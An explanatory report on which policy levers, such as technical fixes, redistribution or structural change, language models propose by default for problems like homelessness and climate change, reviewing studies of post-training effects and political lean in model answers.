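# Which policy levers language models default to when asked to solve social problems

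## Policy levers and what a model's default is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people, including officials, ask them about public problems such as what to do about crime, why rents are so high, or how a country could cut its emissions. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four jobs that models can do in policymaking: collecting material, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. It judges them perhaps most capable at drafting. A first draft already contains a choice of remedies, so it matters which remedies a model proposes when nobody has asked for a particular kind.

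A *policy lever* is a kind of action that a government or organisation can take on a problem, such as a ban, a tax, a cash transfer or a new technology. A model's *default* is the lever it proposes when the request does not name or rule out any. Suppose a council officer asks a model, "How should our city reduce rough sleeping?" The officer has specified the problem and the actor but not the lever. Possible answers fall into roughly seven classes.

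| Class | How it works | A possible answer for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Policing, penalties, surveillance and other ways of making people comply | Ban tents in parks and fine people who pitch them |
| Technical fix | New equipment, infrastructure or software, with social arrangements left as they are | Build an app that matches people to free shelter beds |
| Market instrument | Prices, competition or private provision | Give tenants vouchers to spend with private landlords |
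| Information and education | Knowledge, advice or persuasion | Teach budgeting to people in arrears |
| Services | Staff and facilities that help people directly | Fund outreach teams and addiction treatment |
| Redistribution | Income or wealth moves between groups | Pay poor households an unconditional sum out of a tax on expensive property |
| Structural change | New rules of ownership, power or institutions | Restrict evictions, or move land into community trusts |

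Models produce most of these kinds of answers. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, collected 51,200 answers about poverty and homelessness from 16 models and sorted the key terms into 64 topics. Their list includes vouchers, financial literacy, addiction treatment, unconditional cash transfers, eviction prevention and community land trusts.

### Where the classes come from

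No scheme in policy studies has exactly these seven classes. They are a composite, and most of the parts are decades old.

The best-known short list of policy instruments is Evert Vedung's "carrots, sticks and sermons". Capano and Engeli (2022), in *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research*, compare five widely cited schemes and explain that Vedung sorts instruments by how coercive they are: regulation (sticks) commands, economic means (carrots) reward or charge, and information (sermons) persuades. Olejniczak et al. (2025) distinguish carrots from sticks by noting that people have no obligation to take up an incentive. In this report, the market instruments class comes from Vedung's carrots, and information and education comes from his sermons. Sticks are split into two classes, enforcement and structural change, because they include measures whose supporters seldom vote together,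 such as a police order that moves a rough sleeper on and a law that stops a landlord from evicting.

In 1983, Christopher Hood asked instead what resources a government acts with. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a summary by the International Public Policy Association, gives his four as nodality (sitting at the centre of information networks), authority (the legal power to command or prohibit), treasure (money) and organisation (a stock of people, skills, land, buildings and technology). Services draw mainly on organisation, but other inventories include them more explicitly. One of the lists summarised in Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* begins with "direct provision", and Mark Moore's teaching paper *Analytic Note* reproduces O'Hare's eight verbs of government action, which begin with "make" and "buy".

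Redistribution owes its separate place to the political scientist Theodore Lowi. Lowi (1972), in *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice*, asked whether the coercion behind a policy is remote or immediate, and whether it works on individual conduct or on the environment in which people act. Crossing the two questions gives four types:

- *distributive* policy, such as land grants and subsidies (remote, individual);
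- *regulatory* policy, such as rules against fraudulent advertising (immediate, individual);
- *redistributive* policy, such as a progressive income tax or social security (immediate, environment);
- *constituent* policy, such as setting up a new agency (remote, environment).

Lowi's definition of redistribution is broader than most people's and also includes central-bank control of credit. He used his categories to argue that policies determine politics. Subsidies go with local deals and vote-trading, while redistribution goes with centralised, ideological conflict. If he is right, a model that proposes a subsidy where it could have proposed a transfer is also proposing a policy that would provoke less ideological conflict.

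In the 1980s, McDonnell and Elmore described an early version of structural change in their work on education policy. They called it "system-changing" instruments, which reallocate authority. The technical fix has less basis in scholarship on policy instruments. It comes from critics such as Karen O'Brien, whom Peter and colleagues cite for the argument that climate debate focuses on practical and personal change at the expense of politics.

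*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) draws a distinction that applies across all seven classes. In the i-frame, a problem's source and solution lie in individuals and their behaviour; in the s-frame, they lie in the system of rules, norms and institutions. With smoking, gruesome labels on packets belong to the i-frame, while tobacco taxes and smoking bans belong to the s-frame. The s-frame is much broader than structural change, so a model could neglect structural change entirely and still answer in the s-frame. Chater and Loewenstein count taxes and energy-efficiency standards as systemic even when ownership and power don't change, and they list the spread of new technologies among the great s-frame changes of history.

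Using seven classes is a compromise. A shorter list would be easier to apply, but Howlett, a scholar of policy instruments, warns that pairs such as market versus state encourage people to use crude instruments when they need precise ones. Even with seven classes, some remedies fit badly.

### Remedies that fit badly

A workable rule is to classify a remedy by how it is supposed to act on the problem, and to note separately who imposes it and who pays for it.

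By that rule, a carbon tax is a market instrument because it works by changing prices, but only a state can impose it. Capano and Engeli report the same difficulty with Hood's scheme, where a tax draws on both authority and treasure. Established schemes also disagree on how to class measures closely related to the tax. Vedung classes a tariff as an economic instrument and a sanction as regulation, while Schneider and Ingram class the tariff under authority and the sanction under incentives.

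How researchers classify a policy lever affects their results. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, contrast an *intervention-oriented* perspective, which favours government action to correct market failures, reduce inequality and expand social insurance, with a *market-oriented* one, which favours market outcomes, individual responsibility and limited government. A carbon tax corrects a market failure, so a researcher using this division would count a model's choice of one as support for intervention. Another researcher could count the same choice as support for markets, and neither would be wrong. The use of the revenue also matters. If the state pays it back to households in equal sums, the tax also redistributes income. Without some such compensation, the tax may increase inequality. EnvJustice warns in a short reference entry, *Economic,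 regulatory and voluntary instruments* (2012), that market-based instruments can worsen social inequalities.

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, gives tenants more to spend but doesn't change who owns their homes. Peter and colleagues object on these grounds that it acts on demand and doesn't address supply-side causes such as predatory evictions. But their own topic lists show that basic income is hard to classify. It has its own topic in the poverty list, while a parallel list of climate remedies puts it under "alternative economic system", next to green finance. That label has some merit if the payment is large enough to live on, since people who can refuse a bad job have more power over employers. A modest payment is more safely classed as redistribution.

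Social housing is even harder to classify. When a city builds flats and lets them, it provides a service. When it lets them below the market rent and covers the gap from taxes, it makes a transfer. If it keeps building until it owns half the homes in the city, it has changed who holds power in the housing market. Building a few hundred flats and building half the city's homes differ only in scale, which a one-sentence answer has little room to give. The phrase "affordable housing" is even less clear, because it could mean public building, subsidies to developers or looser planning rules.

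Some remedies don't fit neatly into any one category. A ban on new gas boilers compels people, as enforcement does, but it compels them to change their equipment. A researcher has to choose one label for such remedies, or allow two, and apply the choice consistently. People and software will still sometimes disagree. Peter and colleagues' automatic classifier matched hand-assigned labels 88% of the time, and most of the mismatches were ambiguous terms. For example, "buy less plastic" can be read as individual action, which was the person's label, or as degrowth (the programme of deliberately shrinking consumption), which was the classifier's.

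### Causes, mentions and recommendations

A model's answer can lean in the causes it names, the remedies it mentions, or the remedy it recommends, and a lean in one may not appear in the others.

Most explanations of a social problem start with its causes. A model may attribute rough sleeping to addiction or to high rents. Chater and Loewenstein cite research in which people treat responsibility as divisible, so that emphasising individual causes makes systemic ones seem smaller. But a systemic diagnosis does not guarantee a systemic remedy. *An s-frame agenda for behavioral public policy research* (Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) accuses behavioural scientists of promoting individual solutions to problems that have systemic causes. A model does the same if it attributes rough sleeping to high rents and then advises the reader to draw up a budget.

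Peter and colleagues measure *salience*, which is how often a kind of remedy appears in a model's answers, and distinguish it from the stance an answer takes. The distinction matters particularly for enforcement. In their poverty list, the topic closest to policing is called "carceral role", and its most frequent terms include "criminal justice reform" and "prevent criminalization". A count of mentions would therefore record punishment as a topic even in answers that argue against it.

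A recommendation is what the answer tells the reader to do. It is easy to distinguish from a mention when the answer lists many options, since a model can describe six levers and endorse one. The two are nearly the same when the question asks for the "best" approach in a single sentence, as the questions from Peter and colleagues do. A recommendation may also rest on a belief about a policy's effects, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. Lee and colleagues test such beliefs, which a model could get wrong without recommending anything.

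*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a paper on training assistants with written rules, reproduces a model's answer to the question "How do we get rid of homeless people?" The answer mentions removing people only to condemn the idea. It lists access to housing, social services such as job training and mental health care, and donations of money or time as the most helpful approaches. It refers to the "root causes" of homelessness without naming any. This is a decent answer to an ugly question, but it still favors some policy levers over others. It recommends mostly services, plus private charity, which is hardly a government lever, and does not mention taxes, wages or landlords.

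### Base models, post-training and selection

Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a *base model* on a vast body of text, only to predict how a passage continues. This model doesn't reliably answer questions. It may respond to a question with more questions, or continue in the style of an angry forum post, because text on the internet often continues that way. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward the kinds of answers that raters prefer, and often apply written rules about how an assistant should behave.

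Peter and colleagues had to prompt the assistants and the base models differently. They told the assistants to describe, say, the best concrete solution to a problem in one sentence. They gave the base models the start of a sentence in which a writer is about to state that solution. Some of the paired answers differ widely. On how to survive climate change, the base version of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Allen AI, wrote "solve the economic system and you will solve the climate problem". The post-trained version apparently took "concrete" for the building material and proposed a durable structure of reinforced concrete. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 wrote a plea for plant-based eating, and the post-trained version wrote a sentence about solar and wind power. These are single samples, so they don't show how often either kind of answer occurs. They do show that a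 base model echoes whatever people have written, including rants, and so isn't a neutral source.

Both kinds of model have to select which topics to mention. Peter and colleagues found 64 topics in answers about poverty, and one sentence holds perhaps three or four. A longer answer holds more, but a reader in a hurry may stop after the first. Answers also vary because a model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and usually draws from them at random. The council officer and a colleague who type the same question may therefore get different lists. A default is a tendency across many answers, which is why Peter and colleagues put each of 64 phrasings to each model 50 times.

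The wording of the request also narrows the choice of levers. "Our city" makes national taxes and benefits look out of reach, and "rough sleeping" draws attention to people on pavements rather than families in temporary rooms. No wording leaves every option equally open. The resulting selection can be called *skewed* only relative to a baseline, such as experts, the public, real budgets or a base model, and calling it a fault requires some idea of what users would want after seeing the main options.

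### Three views of the default

Researchers and critics give three competing accounts of how models respond to open-ended requests. The first is that models favour technical fixes and neglect structural change. The second is that they favour state intervention, including redistribution, over markets. The third is that they have little fixed preference among levers, and mostly follow the framing of the question and leave existing arrangements in place.

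The three categories overlap more than their names suggest. A proposal for the government to pay for solar panels on every school is both a technical fix and a state intervention, but it doesn't change who owns the power grid.

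## The view that models favour technical fixes over structural change

Critics of the technology industry described this habit well before ChatGPT. The writer Evgeny Morozov called it "solutionism" in 2013. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) defines the term as the tendency to assume that social problems have engineering solutions, preferably quick and cheap ones. The paper says that technology often helps, but that people buy it where something simpler would work better. In emergencies, for instance, it favours funding professional interpreters over translation software that nobody can guarantee to be safe.

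People who favour technical fixes can still recognise that a problem is systemic. *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects* (2026) examines MD4SG (Mechanism Design for Social Good), a research programme that applies the design of markets and allocation rules to social problems. Its researchers recognise that inequality is systemic, but they propose text-message services and AI systems and leave out collective action and structural change. Models learn from a lot of writing like this, so one might expect them to propose technical fixes even for problems they describe as systemic.

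In *Public policymaking*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (a British anti-poverty charity), MacQuillan makes a broader claim about AI. He argues that a model learns its patterns from the world as it is, so its output rehashes existing arrangements and gives policymakers a performative "fix" that hides the structural problem. Many of his examples concern officials who use algorithms to police benefit claims, which has little to do with what a chatbot recommends.

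His argument about training data is relevant but hasty. The written record of the world as it is includes Marx and tenants' union pamphlets as well as corporate press releases. A base model can imitate any of these, as the base version of Olmo 3 did when it proposed to "solve the economic system". If finished assistants rarely write such things, post-training is the most likely reason.

### Climate answers before and after post-training

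Peter and colleagues tested that explanation in September 2026, and their study is the best evidence for the view. Its main experiment was about climate change, and the answers about poverty came from a follow-up.

The researchers tested 29 models. In each of eight families of open models, they compared a small base model with its post-trained version and with a larger post-trained model. They also tested four fast, cheap models from major developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4) and ClimateGPT, which was specially trained to answer questions about climate.

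The 64 phrasings of the question combine four adjectives (such as "best" and "most efficient"), four nouns (such as "action" and "pathway") and four goals (such as "resolve the climate crisis" and "survive climate change"). Each model answered each phrasing 50 times, for a total of 92,800 answers. GPT-5 mini then extracted the key terms. On 195 answers that the researchers had also marked by hand, it found 94% of the terms they had marked. The researchers grouped a sample of 12,000 terms into topics, corrected the groups by hand, and used software to assign the other 83,568 terms to the most similar topic. This produced 48 topics, including renewable energy, carbon pricing, degrowth and coastal protection.

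For each topic, they then fitted a model of the chance $p$ that an answer mentions it:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + s + f + q$$

Here $a$ is the starting level in base models, and $f$ and $q$ allow for differences between model families and between phrasings of the question. The quantity of interest is $s$, the shift that comes with post-training, expressed as a log-odds ratio. It is zero for base models and has separate values for small and large post-trained models.

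Renewable energy rose the most clearly, with a log-odds ratio of 3.8 in the large models. "Socio-political approaches" and "alternative economic system" both fell. The most common terms in the first of these topics are "collective action", "systemic change" and "political will". In one pair of answers from Google's Gemma 2, the base version called for a transformation of society and a fair transition for everyone affected, while the post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

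Nuclear energy also fell, even though it is a technical fix. So post-training promoted only some technologies, especially solar and wind power.

### How big the shift is

Peter and colleagues wrongly describe a log-odds ratio of 3.8 as making the topic about 45 times more likely to be mentioned. It means that the odds of a mention rose about 45-fold, because $e^{3.8}$ is 44.7. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a topic with a 10% chance of being mentioned has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 44.7 gives 44.7 to 9, or a chance of about 83%. Multiplying the 10% chance itself by 44.7 would give 447%, which is impossible.

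Even an eightfold rise is probably an overestimate for renewable energy. Peter and colleagues say mentions of it become "near-systematic" after post-training. If that means 95% of answers, working backwards with the same arithmetic gives about 30% for the base models. The mention rate would then have roughly tripled, which is still a large effect.

Treating a change in odds as a change in probability is less misleading when a rare topic becomes rarer. Nuclear energy has a log-odds ratio of about -2, which means its odds fall to roughly a seventh. A 10% chance would fall to 1.5%, which is also close to a seventh.

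### The poverty and homelessness test

The follow-up compared the eight base models with large post-trained models on poverty and homelessness. The post-trained models gave more similar answers. Peter and colleagues measured similarity by the average distance in meaning between the key terms, which is zero when all the terms are identical. The average was 0.59 for the post-trained models, compared with 0.71 for the base models.

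They single out four topics in their text. The table adds the two climate topics for comparison and shows how each shift would change a topic's chance of being mentioned if it started at 10%.

| Topic | Log-odds ratio | Odds multiplied by | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | +3.8 | 44.7 | 83% |
| Universal basic income | +3.3 | 27 | 75% |
| Reskilling | +2.4 | 11 | 55% |
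| Nuclear energy | -2.0 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| Landlord reform | -3.1 | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | -3.3 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

Critics of solutionism would predict the fall in landlord reform, but the rest of the poverty results fit their theory less well. The two remedies that rose, reskilling and universal basic income, are not technical fixes. Reskilling is a service that changes the worker and leaves the labour market as it is. Universal basic income is redistribution, which models are supposed to neglect under the simple form of the view. Pension reform, which usually redistributes income as well, fell. On this evidence, post-training makes at least one structural remedy rarer, but what replaces it depends on the problem.

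Four topics out of 64 are a weak basis for a claim about redistribution as a whole. The list also includes wealth taxes, redistributive taxation, rent control and social housing as separate topics, and the researchers plot the effects for these but don't discuss them. Basic income is spread over several topics, including "universal basic income", "ubi" (which also covers unemployment insurance and child benefit) and "citizen dividend". A rise in the first could partly reflect a shift in vocabulary away from the others.

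The wording of the prompts may also have encouraged models to propose basic income. One of the four goals in the poverty prompts was to "guarantee sufficient income and reliable shelter for all", and another was to ensure that everyone has basic financial security. Basic income is almost a literal answer to both. The base models received the same prompts, but assistants follow instructions more closely, which may account for some of the rise. Comparing those prompts with the plainer "solve poverty and homelessness" would help separate the two explanations.

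### How much the method explains

Every prompt in both experiments asked for something "concrete". A model that follows this instruction should avoid "systemic change" and "political will", because neither is a concrete action, though it could still propose a specific structural remedy, such as public ownership of the grid. The drop in socio-political approaches may therefore be partly due to the prompts' wording. Olmo 3's reinforced-concrete answer misread "concrete" as the building material, and this mistake may have been fairly common, since one of the climate topics is materials science, with "low-carbon concrete" and "fly ash" among its most frequent terms.

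The answers also differed in length. Both templates asked for one sentence, and every model had the same length limit, but the base models didn't always stop after a sentence. In the examples that Peter and colleagues print, the base versions of Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 wrote several sentences each, and every post-trained model wrote one. A one-sentence answer will tend to name only the most obvious remedy. This can't easily explain why mentions of renewable energy rose, but it could explain why some other remedies disappeared. The base models' template was also written in the first person, which may have invited more personal opinions.

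"Alternative economic system" is too strong a label for a topic that includes green finance and basic income. Green finance mostly works through private investment, so a fall in this topic could mean fewer market instruments, less redistribution or less structural change. The "degrowth" topic is also ambiguous, because its most common terms are about consuming less, which a household can do without any change in the economy.

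The figure of 3.8 also combines the effects of post-training and scale, because it compares large post-trained models with small base models. For climate, the researchers also compared models of similar size and found that post-training alone narrowed the answers. For poverty, they used only the large post-trained models. Some of the paired models are not closely related. Mistral's base model, which has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is paired with Mistral Medium 3.1, a much newer product.

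Despite these problems, solar panels and wind turbines crowded out other answers across eight model families and 64 phrasings, and the similar-size comparison shows an effect in the same direction as the large one. But the problems make it hard to say how much of the effect would remain if someone asked an ordinary question and let the model answer at length.

The results also may not apply to the assistants that most officials use. The four models from major developers were small or cheap versions, because sampling the best ones thousands of times would have cost too much. Those four mostly followed the same pattern, and mentioned socio-political and alternative economic remedies even less than the open models did. But they mentioned nuclear power much more often, and carbon pricing more often too. Carbon pricing is a market instrument, so these newer models did widen the range of remedies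 towards market policies.

### Brainstorming and a specialised model

If the default is narrow, a user might widen it by asking for more ideas. Peter and colleagues tried this on the same four models. They asked each model for 15 ideas, told it to make them bolder and more different from one another, and then asked the original one-sentence question. The final answers were more varied, and renewable energy no longer appeared in nearly all of them. Alternative economic systems appeared a little more often but were still absent from most answers, and clean transport appeared less often.

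They counted only the final sentence, but a person who asked for 15 ideas would read all 15, so counting the full lists would better show whether brainstorming works in practice. The one exchange they print isn't encouraging. The first list is almost all equipment, buildings and materials, with one item on policy and carbon pricing. When told to be bolder, the model added more compulsion, in the form of a ban on diesel fleets and legal liability for supply chains, but no more structural change. Nothing in either list redistributes income or changes who owns anything.

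ClimateGPT gave the most varied answers of all the post-trained models, and its mix of topics was closest to that of the base models, though it too mentioned alternative economic systems less often than they did. Peter and colleagues conclude that a plurality of views requires many specialised models in place of a few general ones, but one model is weak evidence for this. ClimateGPT differs from the others in its training data and post-training as well as its speciality, and any of these could explain the result. The result also may not hold for models specialised in other subjects, such as housing.

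### Evidence from older chatbots

Earlier researchers had noticed the pattern without comparing base and post-trained models. Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues published *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?* in early 2025. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), three researchers each asked four chatbots 14 questions about each of nine environmental problems, ranging from climate change to soil erosion and plastic in the sea, and collected 1,512 answers. The chatbots were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2, all now several generations old.

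In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven reports that the chatbots avoided radical solutions. They proposed wider use of sustainable technology, along with public awareness and education. They didn't suggest rethinking endless economic growth, and they almost never used the phrase "environmental justice" in their answers. The newer chatbots were no better than the older ones.

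This supports half of the view. The chatbots neglected structural change, but van der Ven was particularly struck by how often they recommended education, which is not a technical fix. They also emphasised governments and public policy and rarely proposed action by businesses or investors. "Incremental" describes these answers better than "technical" does, and an incremental default fits the theory that models preserve existing arrangements at least as well as a technical one would. The researchers also looked for bias using a list they had compiled in advance, so they were more likely to find the kinds on the list than kinds they hadn't thought of.

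For *In the end, the story of climate change was one of hope*, Sommer and von Querfurth (2024) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the prompt "Write a story on climate change" in March 2023 and regenerated the answer until nothing new appeared, which took 14 stories. All began "Once upon a time". In the stories, careless humans damage a beautiful planet, people protest and cooperate, governments invest in renewable energy, and the planet heals in all but one. No story mentioned capitalism or economic growth as a cause or proposed degrowth.

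The researchers sorted the stories by three ways of becoming sustainable. Modernisation relies on new technology within the present economy, transformation changes the economy itself, and control relies on emergency powers and protected enclaves for the rich. Every story fit the modernisation category. When the researchers asked for stories about climate *justice*, ChatGPT kept the same plot but added unequal harm and fair burden-sharing. One of the five stories also had a wealthy elite living in climate-controlled luxury.

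A fairy tale is a poor test of policy advice because the form calls for a simple moral and a happy ending, and about 380 words leaves little room for structural changes such as land reform. But the justice stories show that ChatGPT could write about inequality when asked, so it left the subject out of the first 14 stories by default. The user had to know the term "climate justice" to ask for it, and the people who need the idea most may not know the term.

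### Models that agree with radical statements

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, June 2026) seems to point the other way. The study compared 31 models' answers to questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes with those of 2,552 adults. One scale has seven statements about feelings towards the environment, and the other has ten about beliefs. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both scales, and only four scored lower on both.

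Some of the statements are about much more than solar panels. One is that the industrialised world reached the natural limits to growth long ago. Another is that only a fundamental reorganisation of the economy and of people's way of life can solve environmental problems. If models readily agree with such statements, it is hard to argue that post-training has made them opposed to structural change.

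Models' answers may still never mention structural change unprompted. Kunkel and colleagues gave the model each statement and allowed only a number in reply, whereas Peter and colleagues asked an open question and counted what appeared in the answers. A person can agree in a survey that the economy needs reorganising but talk about heat pumps when a friend asks what to do about climate change. If models behave the same way, the two studies are compatible.

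The survey also has limitations. Its belief scale averages the radical statements with much milder ones, such as the claim that environmental protection improves health, so a model could score well while only weakly agreeing that the economy should be reorganised. The questions about behaviour were almost all about personal choices, such as whether the user should insulate the home, buy an electric car or eat less meat. These questions gave the models no opportunity to prefer a change in the system.

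One result does suggest that the models' radicalism is shallow. Kunkel and colleagues asked models what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost. Most gave figures between 50 and 200 euros, well below the 300 euros at which the German Environment Agency estimates the damage. Eleven stayed at or below about 100 euros, near the price of a permit on the European carbon market, which averaged 73 euros in 2025. The researchers warn against reading much into these prices, because models handle large numbers badly. Even so, a carbon price near the current market level is a modest proposal from a model whose answers support limits to growth.

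The attitudes were also not very stable. When the researchers tested three models with users who introduced themselves as, for example, the finance chief of a large corporation or an employee of a campaigning organisation, the answers changed with the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by an average of 1.9 points on the combined ten-point scales, and GPT-5.2 by 0.7.

### How post-training could narrow the answers

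Research on the variety of model output might partly explain why models would favour technical fixes. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) defines *generative monoculture* as a narrower spread in a model's output than in the human writing it learned from, for a given attribute such as how positive a text is.

One study compared reviews of 742 books by Goodreads readers and Meta's Llama 2 assistant. Readers disagreed about many of the books, and their average score for a book ranged from very negative to very positive. Llama 2's reviews were nearly all positive, even for books that readers disliked. On programming problems, GPT-4 used a smaller range of methods than human programmers did. This was partly useful, because its methods were more often correct and efficient.

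A narrower range of remedies could be useful in the same way if post-training removed only bad ideas about homelessness. But people can't check whether landlord reform works by running it, as they can with a computer program. Wu and colleagues suspect that a preference learned for good reasons carries over to cases where it doesn't fit, as when a general liking for pleasant text leads to praise for every book. In their tests, neither more random sampling nor asking models to write as particular people restored the lost variety.

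The usual method of post-training shows how a slight preference could have such a large effect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics. Besides rewarding answers that raters like, developers penalise the model for moving too far from the base model. The best possible solution gives each answer $y$ a probability of

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

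where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the base model is equally likely to recommend solar panels or public ownership of the grid, and raters like the solar answer slightly more, so that its reward is 0.2 higher. With $\beta$ at 10, the odds in favour of solar rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the model picks it 88% of the time. With $\beta$ at 20 it picks it 98% of the time. In this two-answer case, the shift in log-odds is simply $\beta$ times the difference in reward, so a shift of 3.8 does not require raters to feel strongly.

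Dierking and colleagues also tested this in practice by using multiple-choice questions to train three models to favour one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. When trained by example, the models soon chose that side on nearly every new question, including questions about work and family that the researchers had kept out of the training. The preference also appeared when the models answered in their own words.

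The models then became worse at taking the *other* side when told to. In most of the failures they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and outright refusal was rare. A little extra training in identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. If the same holds for policy levers as for cultural values, a user who asks an assistant for structural remedies might get weaker ones than the base model could have given. Neither team tested this, and Dierking and colleagues caution that real assistants learn from many objectives at once, whereas their models learned from one.

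*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) offers an alternative to the post-training explanation. It argues that predicting the next word already favours common patterns over unusual ones. That may well make base models narrower than human writing. But base models are trained only to predict, and they gave more varied answers than post-trained models in the climate and poverty experiments, so prediction alone can't explain why variety fell after post-training.

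None of this explains why solar panels and basic income won. Raters might prefer remedies that few people oppose. That would explain the rise of renewable energy and the fall of nuclear power and landlord reform, since landlords are obvious opponents, but not the success of basic income, which many people oppose. Raters might instead prefer remedies with a familiar name that fits into one sentence, which would explain basic income and job training but not the fall of nuclear power. Showing raters pairs of equally well-written answers, one proposing job training and the other landlord reform, would test both guesses more directly than counting more topics.

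## The view that models favour state intervention and redistribution

A second group of critics think that models answer questions about social problems with public programmes, new regulation and taxes on the well-off, and mention competition, private provision and the repeal of existing rules late or not at all. These critics would have predicted the rise of universal basic income that Peter and colleagues found after post-training.

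People can hold this view without thinking the proposals are bad; their complaint is that users don't hear the alternatives. David Rozado, who did much of the research behind it, calls rent control, progressive taxation and higher minimum wages legitimate positions. A council officer who asks why rents are so high could learn that planning rules stop developers from building, and that relaxing them might lower rents. If the model talks about rent control and public housing instead, the officer gets one side of a political dispute presented as a neutral briefing. Asking a second chatbot won't help if it leans the same way. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2025) argues that a society whose models all lean one way will consider fewer solutions to its problems. He also expects people to divide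 into those who treat AI as an authority and those who treat it as propaganda.

### Policy recommendations for the United States and Europe

Rozado asked 20 chat models and six base models for policy recommendations for the United States on 27 topics, including housing, energy, immigration and education. A typical prompt asked the model to discuss ways the country could refine its policies on the topic. Each model answered 30 prompts per topic, so the chat models alone gave 16,200 answers. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. By this measure, every chat model's recommendations were predominantly left-leaning. The base models' recommendations also leaned left, but less strongly.

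Rozado also used a measure that does not need a judge. He collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans do, and 1,000 that Republicans use far more. All 20 chat models wrote more like the Democrats. When he applied the same method to a million news articles, the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias, so it does pick up something political. But he concedes that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in ordinary English than Republican ones such as "southern border".

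Rozado's earlier study, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, is more informative about policy levers because it lists the words that models used. He asked 24 models for recommendations for the EU and the UK, and over 80% of the answers leaned left. On housing, most chat models emphasised "social housing" and "rent control", while RightwingGPT, which Rozado had trained on right-leaning text, emphasised developers, construction and supply. On energy, "nuclear energy" was not among the chat models' most frequent terms, which fits the drop in nuclear power that Peter and colleagues found after post-training.

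The rent control result is harder to reconcile with their work, since landlord reform almost disappeared from their post-trained models' answers. Both results could be right, because Rozado's models wrote at length about housing policy, while theirs wrote one sentence about poverty and homelessness. Models may mention rent control in a long answer about housing but leave it out when they have to pick one remedy.

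An answer can also be left-leaning without favouring state intervention. Rozado's American topics include voting rights, gun rights and criminal justice. A proposal to shorten prison sentences would probably count as left-leaning, but it would reduce the state's role. So the 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five answers favoured the state over the market. The judge, GPT-4o mini, adds some uncertainty too, because it comes from the same family as GPT-4o, which Rozado ranks among the four most biased chat models. If the judge leans left, it may label mildly left-wing proposals as centrist, which would make his figures too low. It could also label any new public programme as left-wing, which would make them too high.

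A reader who commented on Rozado's European post thought the main problem was the request itself. Left-wing people tell governments what to do much more often than right-wing people, the reader argued, so asking for policy recommendations will tend to produce left-wing text. The objection has some merit, because a prompt about how a country could refine its policies already makes the government the actor. But governments can also deregulate, sell assets or cut taxes, and RightwingGPT gave market-friendly answers to the same requests. The prompt therefore allows market remedies, but most chat models didn't propose them.

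Newer models still lean left on average, though they differ a lot. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a test that the Washington Post ran in 2026. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, which are clear cases of redistribution and state provision. But the test also covered the death penalty, trans rights and military conquest, so the overall percentages are only a loose measure of the models' views on economic policy.

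### Beliefs about what policies do

Lee and colleagues tested models' beliefs about the effects of policies against published research, which gave them something Rozado lacked: an answer key.

They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and a sign, which records whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. Four language models, which did not see the published result, then stated the sign that a supporter of government intervention would expect and the sign that a supporter of markets would expect. For example, a supporter of markets would expect a corporate tax to reduce business investment. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94% of them and the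 other 98%.

The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 of the 1,056 cases: the intervention side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. Lee and colleagues then gave 20 models the setting, the cause and the outcome, and asked them for the sign of the effect.

On average, the models were right on 70.3% of the findings that favoured intervention and 59.8% of those that favoured markets. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the pro-intervention findings. The average gap was 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones, and it persisted across five variations of the prompt. It was largest in health care (20.2 points) and welfare (14.7 points), and almost absent in trade (1.0 point), although only 38 findings were about trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the pro-market findings, by 0.9, 3.3 and 0.4 points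 respectively.

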